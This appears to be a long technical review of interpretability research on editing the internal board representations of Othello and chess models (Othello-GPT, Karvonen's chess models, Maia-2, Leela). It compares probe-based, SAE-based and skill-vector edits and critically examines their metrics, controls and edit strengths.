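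Nanda presented the first linear edits in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Baldwin observes that the newly legal moves in those edits had significantly lower probability than the moves that had been legal before. Nanda said the work took about 20 hours and probably had mistakes in the finer details.

The problem seems avoidable. In one of Baldwin's examples, he flipped two discs by adding vectors at layer 4 only. The newly legal moves received about the same probability as the other legal moves, and the newly illegal ones received almost none. He got similar results when he placed a disc on an empty square. These are single examples, and he tuned the strength of the edits by hand, so they show that such edits can succeed but not how often they do.

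Brodjian and colleagues measured the probabilities over 1,000 cases. Their Edit Index considers only the tiles whose legality changes:

Edit Index = (d_original − d_target) ÷ (d_original + d_target)

Here d_original is the distance between the edited model's probabilities and the correct ones for the original board, and d_target is the distance to the correct ones for the target board. The index is −1 if the edit does nothing and +1 if it works perfectly. A one-layer edit along the directions of a linear probe scored +0.82, so the prediction was about ten times closer to the target board than to the original. Over all tiles, however, the edit removed only 70% of the error in the probabilities. These figures come from a different model and edit, so we can't compare them directly with the 96% that Li and colleagues' edit achieved on rankings. But they suggest that rankings overstate how well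 an edit works.

Edits can also change tiles that the researcher meant to leave alone. Baldwin flipped a disc on A1, a change that should not have affected any legal move. According to the probe, the disc on B2 also changed colour, and the model gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the target board but illegal on the board that the probe now read. The vectors for A1 and B2 overlap, and Baldwin could not tell whether the model itself mixes the two tiles or whether the probe had learned that their colours tend to go together.

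### Where in the network and when in the game

Editing a single layer often works if it is the right layer, although Li and colleagues thought this unlikely. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested such edits with pairs of legal moves from the same position, so every target board was reachable. They ran the model on the game with the second move, edited one layer so that the probe decoded the board after the first move, and compared the resulting next-move scores with those of a model that had received the first move. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

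Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the model's moves, even though linear probes read the board almost perfectly there. The model no longer uses the board information in those layers to choose a move, so someone who checked such an edit only with the probe would think it had succeeded.

Two other studies found that edits work best in about the same part of the network. Baldwin replaced the entire activation with one computed from a board in a different game, about 28,000 times. His error was lowest after layers 4 and 5, although his probe was most accurate at layer 6. Brodjian and colleagues found that edits to a single layer work best after layers 4 and 5 and fail from layer 6 onwards. They infer that the model computes a representation of the board from the game's history by the middle of the network, then uses it to compute the legal moves.

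The number of layers matters too. Hazineh and colleagues trained a model with one layer and one attention head, which still played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models, but editing the board representation did not control the next move. This may be because only a linear map from the activation to the scores follows the single layer, and a linear map cannot compute whether a line of opposing discs ends in one of the mover's own. A model with four layers and one head responded to edits much like the 8-layer model.

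Editing one layer probably has a weaker effect late in the game because other parts of the network can supply the original answer. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about move 30 onwards, the model often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the few remaining empty tiles tend to be legal moves, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board may be enough. But the board still matters at this stage. When they edited every layer in 1,000 positions after move 30, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

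In their later paper on world models, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the activations to scratch paper that several layers read and write on. A researcher can read the board from one layer but may have to edit several layers to control it.

### Changing the rules of the game

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from models trained on standard Othello. The board representation does not seem to depend on the particular network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models learned to predict the next move almost perfectly and developed very similar board features. Two studies from 2026 varied the game instead of the network.

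In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on games from two rule sets. In one variant, DelFlank, a move removes the trapped discs instead of flipping them, and a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own. The researchers used the vectors from a probe trained on one game to edit the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even for standard Othello and DelFlank, whose vectors are only moderately similar. So the models largely share one board representation between the games and apply different rules to it.

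When a model has learned two games, it is harder to choose the board against which to check its moves. The same opening can be valid in both games and lead to two different boards, with different legal moves on each. Until the moves played so far are enough to identify the game, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the two sets of legal moves. An experimenter therefore has to state the rules as well as the target board. Chawla and colleagues also found that editing activations in the middle layers could switch which rules the model applied to an ambiguous opening.

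Brodjian and colleagues trained separate models on simplified rules and found that even a very accurate probe of the board does not guarantee good edits. They compared three methods. The first makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target, and the second uses gradient descent on a two-layer probe. The third, an inverse map, uses a network trained to produce an activation from a board, and replaces the model's own activation with that output. In the table, probe skill is the share of a simple guesser's errors that a linear probe avoids, and the last three columns give the Edit Index.

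| Rules | Probe skill | Linear probe | Gradient descent | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Place next to own disc, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In the last row, with standard placement and no flips, every game fills in the same checkerboard, so each tile can hold only one colour. A probe can read the colours perfectly from which tiles are full. The model never needs to represent colour separately, so the edit has nothing to change.

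The third row is more surprising, because legal moves in that game do depend on colour. No game of this variant can reach a board with a single flipped disc, but that does not seem to explain the result, since an inverse map trained only on positions at the same move number as the edit scored +0.86 on the same boards. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that simpler rules let a model predict well without compressing the history into a board. In this game a disc's colour never changes, so the model can recover it from the original move when needed. On this view, edits work well in standard Othello partly because flips make it hard to predict moves without representing the board. The hypothesis fits the results, but the variants also differ in difficulty, and all the models share one architecture.

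### The model trained on championship games

The strongest results all come from models trained on random games. Before any edit, Li and colleagues' championship model made an illegal top prediction in 5.17% of positions, about 500 times as often as the main model. The two-layer probe misclassified at least 9.4% of tiles for the championship model, or about six per board, compared with about one for the main model. Edits to the championship model that rely on this probe therefore start from a partly wrong board.

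According to Karvonen, the earlier researchers tried the same editing techniques on this model and had poor results. He gives no figures, so it is unclear how badly the edits failed. The edits did have some effect. When Li and colleagues changed one tile at a time in the championship model, the tiles that made a move legal usually had a large influence on that move's probability, but so did many other tiles. This is reasonable for a model of expert play, since strong players consider the whole board when choosing among legal moves. A poor score could therefore partly reflect the ranking measure, which is less suited to models of human play.

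Karvonen suspected that the main problem was the small number of games. Few human Othello games have been recorded, whereas billions of human chess games are online. He therefore trained his chess models on 16 million of them to test whether board edits could work on a model that had learned from human play.

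## Removing pieces in chess models

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen deleted the piece that the model was about to move. He removed it from the board in a chess program and used the probe's column for that piece to remove it from the model's activations. He checked whether five sampled moves from each position were legal on the board with the piece and on the board without it.

| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the target board |
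|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, fewer than half of the moves are legal on the target board, mainly because the model still moves the deleted piece. In the 8-layer model, the edit recovers 84% of the loss in legal moves, close to the 87% calculated earlier for the 16-layer model. Each figure is based on 25,000 sampled moves, so the sampling error is under one percentage point.

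### How many moves depended on the deletion

After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, and 85.4% were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone. The share could be at most 14.6%, because all such moves are illegal on the original board and only 14.6% of the model's moves were illegal there. For the 8-layer model, the minimum is 8.6% and the maximum is 18.2%.

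Karvonen attributes the edited model's lower score on the original board to moves onto squares that are occupied there. General damage to the model may also have contributed, but moves that are illegal on both boards lower both scores equally, so damage can't explain why the model scored higher on the target board.

Still, between 77% and 85% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on both boards, so we can learn little about the edit from them. Karvonen also did not collect the unedited model's moves in real games that lead to the same positions, so we can't tell whether 6.6% is about right or far too low.

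### Other vectors of the same length

Davis and colleagues deleted pieces in the same way from a 12-layer model trained on 94 million games. They compared the probe's column with a random vector and an activation from later in the same game, all scaled to the same length. They report mean LMPM, the probability the model assigns to tokens that can be part of a legal move, over 498,058 interventions.

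| Vector added | Board used for scoring | Mean LMPM |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0.997 |
| Probe's column, with its sign reversed | target | 0.888 |
| Activation from six tokens later | original | 0.550 |
| Activation from six tokens later | board six tokens later | 0.620 |

In a second set of interventions, the unedited model scored 0.410 on the target board. If it scored the same in the first set, the probe edit recovered 81% of the drop. That is close to Karvonen's result, although the two studies used different notations, models and measures. Davis and colleagues don't give a mean score for the probe edits on the original board, so we can't calculate how many of their model's moves were newly legal.

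Random vectors had almost no effect. The model's top-ranked square stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, but this control is easy to pass because a random vector of 768 numbers is nearly at right angles to any given direction the model might use. Its component along that direction is typically 1/√768, or about 4%, of its length. A harder control would delete a piece that the model was not about to move and check that its top-ranked move stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists controls of matched size and measurements of unintended effects as separate tests, and a random vector provides only the first.

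Adding activations from later in the game disrupted the model. Davis and colleagues conclude that such a vector contains too much information and a random one too little. However, they added the later activation to the current one at a fixed strength of 0.5, whereas ordinary activation patching replaces the current one. The edited activation therefore mixes a later position with the current one, which remains at full strength. The result unsurprisingly matches neither board and is little evidence of what true patching would do. In Othello, Baldwin replaced whole activations with some success, as did Brodjian's group.

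The two scores for this edit are also puzzling. They add up to 1.17, so on average at least 0.17 of the probability must be on tokens that count as legal on both boards. But six tokens are three turns, so White is to move on one board and Black on the other, and hardly any square can be a legal starting square for both. Landing squares could overlap more, but it is unclear from the article how many tests involved them. The scores show that this edit did much worse than the probe edit, but I would not rely on them for more precise comparisons.

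**Several squares at once.** Probe columns can also be combined. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then added this vector, where W(d7) is the probe's column for a black pawn on d7:

v = W(d7) + W(e5) − W(d5) − W(e7)

The edit puts Black's pawns where they would be after e2e4 e7e5, a position in which White's pawn on e4 has no legal move. The edited model gave a 76% probability to moving the pawn on d2 and almost none to moving the pawn on e4.

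This example is a weak test because a model that merely stopped moving the e4 pawn would pass. White has 31 legal moves on the original board and 29 on the target board, and all 29 are also legal on the original board. By far the most common human reply to e2e4 e7e5 is to move the knight from g1, so a model that treated the edited position like the real one should probably have preferred moving the piece on g1 to moving the one on d2.

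### Where in the network to edit

Both groups found that edits work best in the middle layers, as in Othello. Karvonen got his best results by editing four consecutive layers of the 8-layer model and five alternate layers of the 16-layer model. He scaled each probe column to length 1, then multiplied it by 1.5 for the 8-layer model and 2.0 for the 16-layer model. The more layers he edited, the smaller the edit he needed at each one, which makes sense because the edits add up in the residual stream.

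He also made larger edits to single layers of the 8-layer model. The last column below is the recovered share, calculated from his figures.

| Layer edited | Legal on the target board | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −57% |
| 2 | 23.0% | −31% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 55% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 76% |
| 6 | 77.2% | 62% |
| 7 | 56.8% | 27% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 3% |

Edits to the first two layers lowered the model's score from 41.0% to 23.0%, presumably because they disturbed the model before it had worked out the position. An edit to the last layer had almost no effect. Chawla and colleagues describe last-layer edits in their Othello models as a late remapping of the output, which cannot change the earlier computation.

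Edits work best one layer before the layer where Karvonen's probe reads this model's board most accurately. A preprint of the article by Davis and colleagues contains a similar comparison, which the published version leaves out. Their probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best at layers 3 to 7. Edits to the token embeddings or to the output of layer 1 had very little effect. Davis and colleagues conclude that edits work best at the layer where the model first establishes the relevant information.

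The preprint presents these results as a breakdown of the same interventions that produced the average of 0.888, which can't be quite right. If edits to the embeddings had little effect, the model's top-ranked square should have stayed the same after most of them. It stayed the same in only 0.05% of all cases, so the average probably leaves out the edits that didn't change it.

Two of Karvonen's variants did slightly worse than simple subtraction. In one, he also added the column for an empty square, although an "empty" vector is what *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* used to erase Othello discs. In the other, he chose the strength s separately for each activation so that the probe's score for the piece always ended up at the same value t:

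s = (x·p − t) ÷ (v·p)

p is the probe's column and v is the subtracted vector. If the score starts at 6, the target t is −10 and v·p is 4, then the strength s is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Pieces that the probe detects more strongly get a larger s. With t at −10, setting the strength this way did one or two percentage points worse than using a single fixed strength. If the model's later layers responded to exactly what the probe measures, equalising the score should have helped. The small loss suggests that they respond to something related to what the probe measures but not identical to it.

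### Edits built from sparse autoencoder features

Davis and colleagues report that edits based on SAEs succeed 41% of the time, compared with 88% for edits based on ordinary probes. But the unedited model also scores 41.0% on the target board, so the SAE edits achieved almost nothing. Their improvement over the unedited model was statistically significant because the sample contained 403,848 interventions, but the reported p-values correspond to gains of less than one percentage point if the groups were similar in size.

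The researchers built two kinds of edit. For the first, they trained a linear probe on the 12,288 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of on the model's activations, then used the SAE's decoder to convert the probe's columns into vectors in activation space. For the second, they averaged the features over positions with a certain piece on a certain square and subtracted the average over positions without it.

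They think this happens because nothing in an SAE's training makes its features correspond to chess pieces. The training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, so a feature may combine unrelated facts if that reduces the error. They consider this a bigger cause than any information lost by keeping the features sparse.

The researchers' own measurements suggest a problem that arises before any editing. The table shows how accurately each kind of probe identified what was on each square.

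| Layer | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

A probe that reads only the token embeddings, before the first layer, scores 0.78. At layers 3 to 5, where ordinary edits start to work, the probe on SAE features scores no higher. That probe barely detects pawns, so it can hardly supply a direction for removing one. The SAE features are more informative at layer 10, but even ordinary edits are less effective there.

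Sparsity may also matter more than Davis and colleagues think. Their SAEs use about 14 features per activation on average, while a game starts with 32 pieces on the board. That is too few for one feature per piece, unless the SAE records only what has changed since the start of the game.

The failure of the second kind of edit may have little to do with SAEs. Because the decoder is linear, decoding a difference between average features gives

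W_dec · (mean f with the piece − mean f without it) = mean x̂ with the piece − mean x̂ without it

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This is almost the ordinary difference of averages, the method behind Karvonen's skill vector, and it has the same weakness of including every other systematic difference between the two sets. An ordinary difference of averages might therefore fail too. Davis and colleagues do not report that comparison, so we don't know how much of the failure to attribute to the SAE.

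Davis and colleagues avoided a common problem with SAE edits by adding their vectors to the original activation, which preserved whatever the SAE failed to capture. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, replacing an activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction removes that information, and this loss alone can damage the output.

No Othello or chess study seems to have edited a board more successfully with SAE features than with a probe. The results that favour SAEs come from reading a model's internal state. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* favours SAEs over linear probes for interpreting an Othello model. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used SAEs to detect illegal moves in Othello games. They measured how far the model's activation shifts from one move to the next, and looked for a change around the illegal move. With ordinary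 activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With features from a gated SAE, the same design that Davis and colleagues used, this rose to about 75%. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether editing activations can push the model towards illegal moves.

Other results on reading the board from a model's internal state are less favourable. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on chess and Othello models. According to Davis and colleagues, the SAEs captured some of the board, but less than linear probes did. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) edits sparse features in Leela to trace how the network arrives at a move, rather than to change the position.

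### How strong the edit should be

Davis and Sukthankar had earlier studied how the strength of an edit affects the result. They deleted the model's favourite piece at each point in the first 25 moves of 500 games, with strengths η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They found a narrow workable range, centred at move x on approximately

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

The 2026 article instead uses a strength of 0.5 throughout.

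| Move | Centre of the range, H(x) | The fixed strength of 0.5 compared with H(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 10% lower |
| 3 | 0.33 | 49% higher |
| 10 | 0.30 | 67% higher |

With a suitable edit strength, mean LMPM was about 0.92. Davis and Sukthankar describe this as succeeding 92% of the time, but the figure is an average probability rather than the share of edits that succeeded. It may also be slightly too high, because they don't mention testing the chosen strengths on a separate set of games.

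H(x) barely declines after the third move. By then it is within 0.05 of its final value, and the strengths they tried were 0.05 apart. They also describe the first move as an exception, because it needs a stronger edit and tolerates one that is far too strong. The exponential curve therefore depends on very few moves. In practice, the formula means using a strength of about 0.3, with more for the first move or two.

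Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the best strength falls because each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the ones before it. They also suggest the range narrows because the activations hold more detailed information later in the game, which a large edit can overwrite. They tested neither idea. The first explanation doesn't fit the curve especially well, since each new token's share should keep shrinking after move 3.

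The scaling of the edit may also contribute to the decline. LayerNorm rescales every activation to the same length, √768, before it applies its learned adjustments. A given η therefore adds a vector of roughly the same length at every position in a layer, however long the original activation is. Longer activations would need a larger η for the same relative change. This could explain the decline if activations are longer at the start of a game, but neither study reports their lengths.

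The fixed strength of 0.5 seems too high according to the formula. The tests in the 2026 article fall between the second and ninth moves, where 0.5 is 27% to 67% above H(x). Mean LMPM was still 0.888, only slightly below 0.92, so the workable range may be wider than the 2025 abstract suggests. In the abstract's own example, an edit with η = 1 successfully deleted White's pawn from e4. A pawn cannot stand there before White's second move, so the centre of the range was at most 0.39. After that edit, the model gave 0.39 of its probability to the pawn on d2 and 0.30 to the knight on g1.

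The two edit strengths may not be fully comparable, because neither study specifies exactly which layers its main results cover, and Karvonen found that editing more layers requires a smaller change at each one. Researchers would have to measure the strengths again before using them on another model.

### The moves that are still illegal

Even a successful deletion leaves the model much less reliable than usual. Karvonen's 16-layer model made illegal moves 8.0% of the time after the edit, compared with 0.1% for the unedited model on the original board. Davis and colleagues found that the probability on illegal tokens rose from 0.003 to 0.112. An edited model that kept making illegal moves at a rate of 8% would have only a 19% chance of playing 20 legal moves in a row. Neither group tested this, since they scored only the next move or token.

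The errors are probably concentrated in a minority of positions. The probe edits of Davis and colleagues had a mean LMPM of 0.888 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and most scores were close to the top of the scale. For example, if nine edits in ten scored 0.95 and the tenth scored 0.33, the mean would be 0.888 and the standard deviation almost 0.19. The model's original top-ranked square almost never stayed on top, so the failures can't simply be edits that had no effect. The deleted piece may still have kept some probability in second or third place.

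Neither group reports what kinds of illegal move remain. The model might:

- move the deleted piece after all;
- move another piece through an obstacle or onto a piece of its own side;
- leave its king under attack along a line that the deletion opened;
- produce text that is not a move.

Moving the deleted piece suggests that the edit was too weak, while moving a bishop through a pawn suggests that it was too strong or disturbed the neighbouring squares. Karvonen found that his probe read the positions of other pawns less distinctly after an edit. His totals don't separate the two kinds of error, but a chess program could easily sort the sampled moves. Cao and colleagues similarly sort an unedited Othello model's illegal moves into moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player.

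The preprint by Davis and colleagues comes closest to a breakdown for edited chess models, sorting the 286,000 deletions of black pieces by type and square. Most combinations worked consistently well. The worst results were for black queens on White's first row, especially on a1. Davis and colleagues suspect a connection with promotion, because black pawns promote on that row and their model has trouble predicting promotion tokens. Another possible reason is that a black queen rarely reaches that row in the first nine moves, so the model and the probe will have been trained on few such positions, and the averages may rest on few cases.

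The same breakdown confirms that some edits deleted a king. A side without a king cannot be in check, so a chess program has fewer reasons to reject its moves. These cases should therefore be scored separately.

Many of the remaining errors may be avoidable, since Karvonen reached about 98% when he searched for a suitable strength in each position. If most of that gain isn't luck, the probe's direction is usually adequate and the difficulty is choosing the right strength for each position. His attempt to set the strength from the probe's score did not solve this.

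## Changing how a model plays without changing the board

Unlike a state edit, behaviour steering should change only which legal moves the model prefers. A move that is legal only on some other board therefore counts as an error.

An edit counts as a state edit, rather than behaviour steering, if it changes something the rules depend on. Karvonen's skill vector arguably changes what the model represents as true about how good the players in the game record are. But the rules of chess are the same for strong and weak players, so the edit should not change which moves are legal. An edit that made the model treat castling as unavailable would be a state edit, because the availability of castling affects which moves are legal.

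### Behaviour and validity can change separately

The probability of a legal move m is the product of two numbers:

p(m) = L × π(m)

Let L be the total probability that the model gives to legal moves, and let π(m) be the share of L that goes to a legal move m. Steering should change π and keep L close to 1, but an edit can change either one without changing the other.

After e2e4 e7e5 d1h5 b8c6 f1c4 g8f6, White can checkmate by moving the queen from h5 to f7. Moving it to h8, for example, would be illegal because the queen can't jump over the pawn on h7. Suppose the unedited model gives the checkmate a probability of 80%, and a researcher edits the activations to make the model play worse. The table shows four possible results of the edit.

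| Preferences among legal moves | Output | Checkmate (h5f7) | Other legal moves | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | valid | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| changed | valid | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| unchanged | often invalid | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| changed | often invalid | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The researcher wants the result with 20% on checkmate and nothing on illegal moves. If checkmate gets 40% and illegal moves get 50%, checkmate is still four times as likely as the other legal moves combined, so the edit has only made the model play illegal moves. Someone who recorded only how often the model gave checkmate would see a fall from 80% to 40% and could mistake this for weaker play.

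### The skill vector

Karvonen first checked whether his models estimate the players' skill. He trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size.

He then added or subtracted the skill vector, the difference between average activations in high-skill and low-skill games. He made this edit at every token of the game record. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, about 1300 Elo. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

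| Model | Start of the game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector more than doubles the 16-layer model's win rate after a random opening, but helps only a little in standard games. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. In support of this, his probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly opened games as low-skill. On this account, the edit corrects a misleading estimate of skill rather than adding new ability, and it helps less in standard games because there is little to correct.

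The gains are better evidence of steering than the losses, because almost any damage to a chess model makes it lose more often, but damage is very unlikely to raise its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of the fall to 11.9% comes from general damage, but Karvonen reports no such test for skill.

Karvonen did require more than 98% of the edited models' moves to be legal. Larger edits produced illegal moves and random characters, much as overly strong steering makes ordinary prose incoherent. A model at the 98% threshold would still break the rules about ten times as often as the unedited 16-layer model, and would have a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one. If an illegal move lost the game, this alone could reduce a win rate of 69.6% to about 31%. Karvonen doesn't report the exact legal move rates or how illegal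 moves were treated in these games, so it is unclear how much of the fall in win rate reflects worse choices among legal moves.

Some skill edits met the legality condition used in tuning and still changed the win rate a great deal. Because of that condition, the 98% figure is not evidence that skill edits generally preserve legality. Plotting the win rate and the legal move rate at every edit strength could show how closely the two effects are linked. If the win rate rises long before the legal move rate falls, the strength needs no careful tuning, but if both change at about the same strength, the edit is useful only within a narrow range.

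Where the skill edit is made may help explain why moves stay legal. The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, whereas the board probes were most accurate in the middle layers or somewhat later. Karvonen suspects that the model works out the board and some candidate moves while it separately estimates skill, and that the skill estimate influences the choice of move near the end. His best strengthening edit to the 16-layer model covered layers 11 to 15, while the board edits ran from layer 5 to layer 13. A late edit could change which move the model chooses without disturbing how it works out the board. However, his best weakening edit covered layers 1 to 15, so the edit doesn't have to be confined to late layers.

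In Karvonen's appendix, vectors derived from the skill probe reduced the win rate in standard games further than the difference of averages did, to 7.9% for the 16-layer model and 3.8% for the 8-layer model. Yet he describes the difference of averages as more successful in all his skill tests, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. He may have judged success by more than the win rate. A lower win rate also does not always mean that a weakening edit worked better, since some of the drop could come from illegal moves.

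### Checking that the model still represents the position

Two positions can have the same legal moves, so counting how many of a model's moves are legal can miss a change in the position it represents. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, Black's knight on c6 defends the pawn on e5. Suppose an edit meant to make the model more aggressive leads it to play f3e5, which loses a knight for a pawn. The model may now value captures more highly, or it may no longer represent the knight on c6. White has the same legal moves with or without that knight, so checking legality can't distinguish between these explanations.

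Jiao and colleagues used probes to look for this kind of change in Maia-2, the network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether the player to move attacks the piece on e5 more times than the opponent defends it. In the example, the answer is no with the knight on c6 and yes without it.

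The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. Maia-2 therefore represents many of the threats that it does not act on when it imitates a weak player. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Although this edits weights rather than activations, it confirms that the weak setting retains enough information to choose much better moves.

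Their activation edit amplifies SAE features:

1. Find the SAE features that best distinguish positions with a given concept from positions without it.
2. Multiply up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20.
3. Decode the result and substitute it for the feed-forward output of the network's last block.

The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move. For comparison, the researchers amplified random features in the same way.

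| Rating setting | No edit | Random features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% |

Jiao and colleagues kept only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting, so almost anything that changes its move there can raise the score. This makes the comparison with random features important. Random features raised the score by only 1.9 percentage points in the lowest band, while concept features raised it by 28.3.

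However, the edit depends on the experimenters knowing which concept matters in each position. Each test uses positions in which the best move responds to a particular concept, such as a threat to a piece on one square, and the edit amplifies the features for that concept. Maia-2 still has to find the move. The result is good evidence that Maia-2 can act on a threat that it represents but that normally doesn't affect its move. It is weaker evidence that the edit would improve Maia-2's play in general, because nobody would identify the relevant concept for it in a real game.

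After the edit, the probes read the concepts slightly better than before, by 0.86 percentage points on average. Jiao and colleagues treat changes of less than one point as practically equivalent, and the 90% confidence interval, 0.73 to 0.98, falls just within that limit. A small increase is expected because amplifying a feature should make its concept easier to read. Multiplication also limits side effects. A feature at zero stays at zero, so the edit can strengthen a threat the model already represents but can't easily create a new one.

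Unlike a legality count, this test provides some evidence against the explanation that Maia-2 chose different moves because the edit had changed its representation of the position. The probes cover only the chosen concepts, so they could still miss a change elsewhere on the board.

Jiao and colleagues don't report how often the edited Maia-2 network's moves were legal. They chose the number of features and the strength by how often the network found the best move on training positions, without considering legality. They evaluated its chosen moves with a chess engine, which makes sense only for legal moves, but they don't mention removing illegal moves from its output. It is unclear whether the network avoided illegal moves by itself or whether something outside it filtered them out.

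### Steering Leela away from safe play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, steered the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. They first used the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move each layer would favour. In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these puzzles "forgotten" and collected 8,648 of them.

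In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, giving up material for a larger gain later. Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates the probability of winning, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this estimate is higher after the correct move than after Leela's move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly.

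To test this, they needed a number for how much a set of move probabilities favours some property c of a position, such as the threats that the opponent poses. They used the average change that a move brings about:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(current position)], summed over all legal moves m

They calculated how Δc responds to small changes in the activations, averaged the result over positions from ordinary play, and used the average as a steering direction.

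Steering worked best at the second-to-last layer, in the direction that makes Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela's solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. At the best single strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Steering with random vectors did much worse.

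Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides solutions the network has already found. Part of the gain must have another source, because the edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to override. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them for that reason alone. The edited network did solve a larger share of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, 62.4%, as one would expect if the override explains part of the gain.

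The solve rate also doesn't show how the edit works. Leela might represent the opponent's threats as before but give them less weight, or it might represent them less clearly. Either change could make it favour a sacrifice, but only the change in weight would be behaviour steering in the sense used here. Probes for threats like those in the Maia-2 study could help distinguish the two.

Legal moves are no evidence here that an edit left Leela undamaged. Sandmann and colleagues describe Leela's output as a distribution over legal moves, and they build on code by Jenner and colleagues that excludes illegal ones.

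### What a mask over illegal moves hides

A mask like Leela's, which removes illegal moves before the softmax, keeps π and discards L. In the checkmate example, the damaged model puts 40% on checkmate, 10% on other legal moves and 50% on illegal moves. Masking changes this to 80% on checkmate and 20% on other legal moves, the same as in the undamaged model. The mask therefore guarantees valid output but hides any damage to the model's ability to follow the rules.

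Masking illegal moves is reasonable in a chess program, since there is no benefit in letting it make them. It is a problem only for someone who wants to know what an edit did to the model. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) is a useful example because it describes its mask explicitly. The study steers an earlier Maia network that imitates players rated 1500, and it applies the mask when constructing the edit, setting its strength and evaluating it.

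Their method addresses a weakness in differences of averages. Suppose a network sees only the current position, and a researcher wants it to choose one move over another. The activation before the decision is the same whichever move follows, so subtracting one average from the other gives zero:

h − h = 0

Karvonen's model doesn't have this problem, because it reads the whole game and strong and weak players leave different records. Poupart and colleagues instead calculate which change to the activation h would make a rewarded move a more likely:

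v = average of (reward − baseline) × ∂ log π(a)/∂h

The reward is 1 for the solution to a puzzle and 0 for any other move, and the baseline is a typical reward. The researchers built one vector from 40 puzzles for each of three tactics:

- a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once;
- a pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it;
- a skewer, in which a valuable piece has to move and exposes the one behind it.

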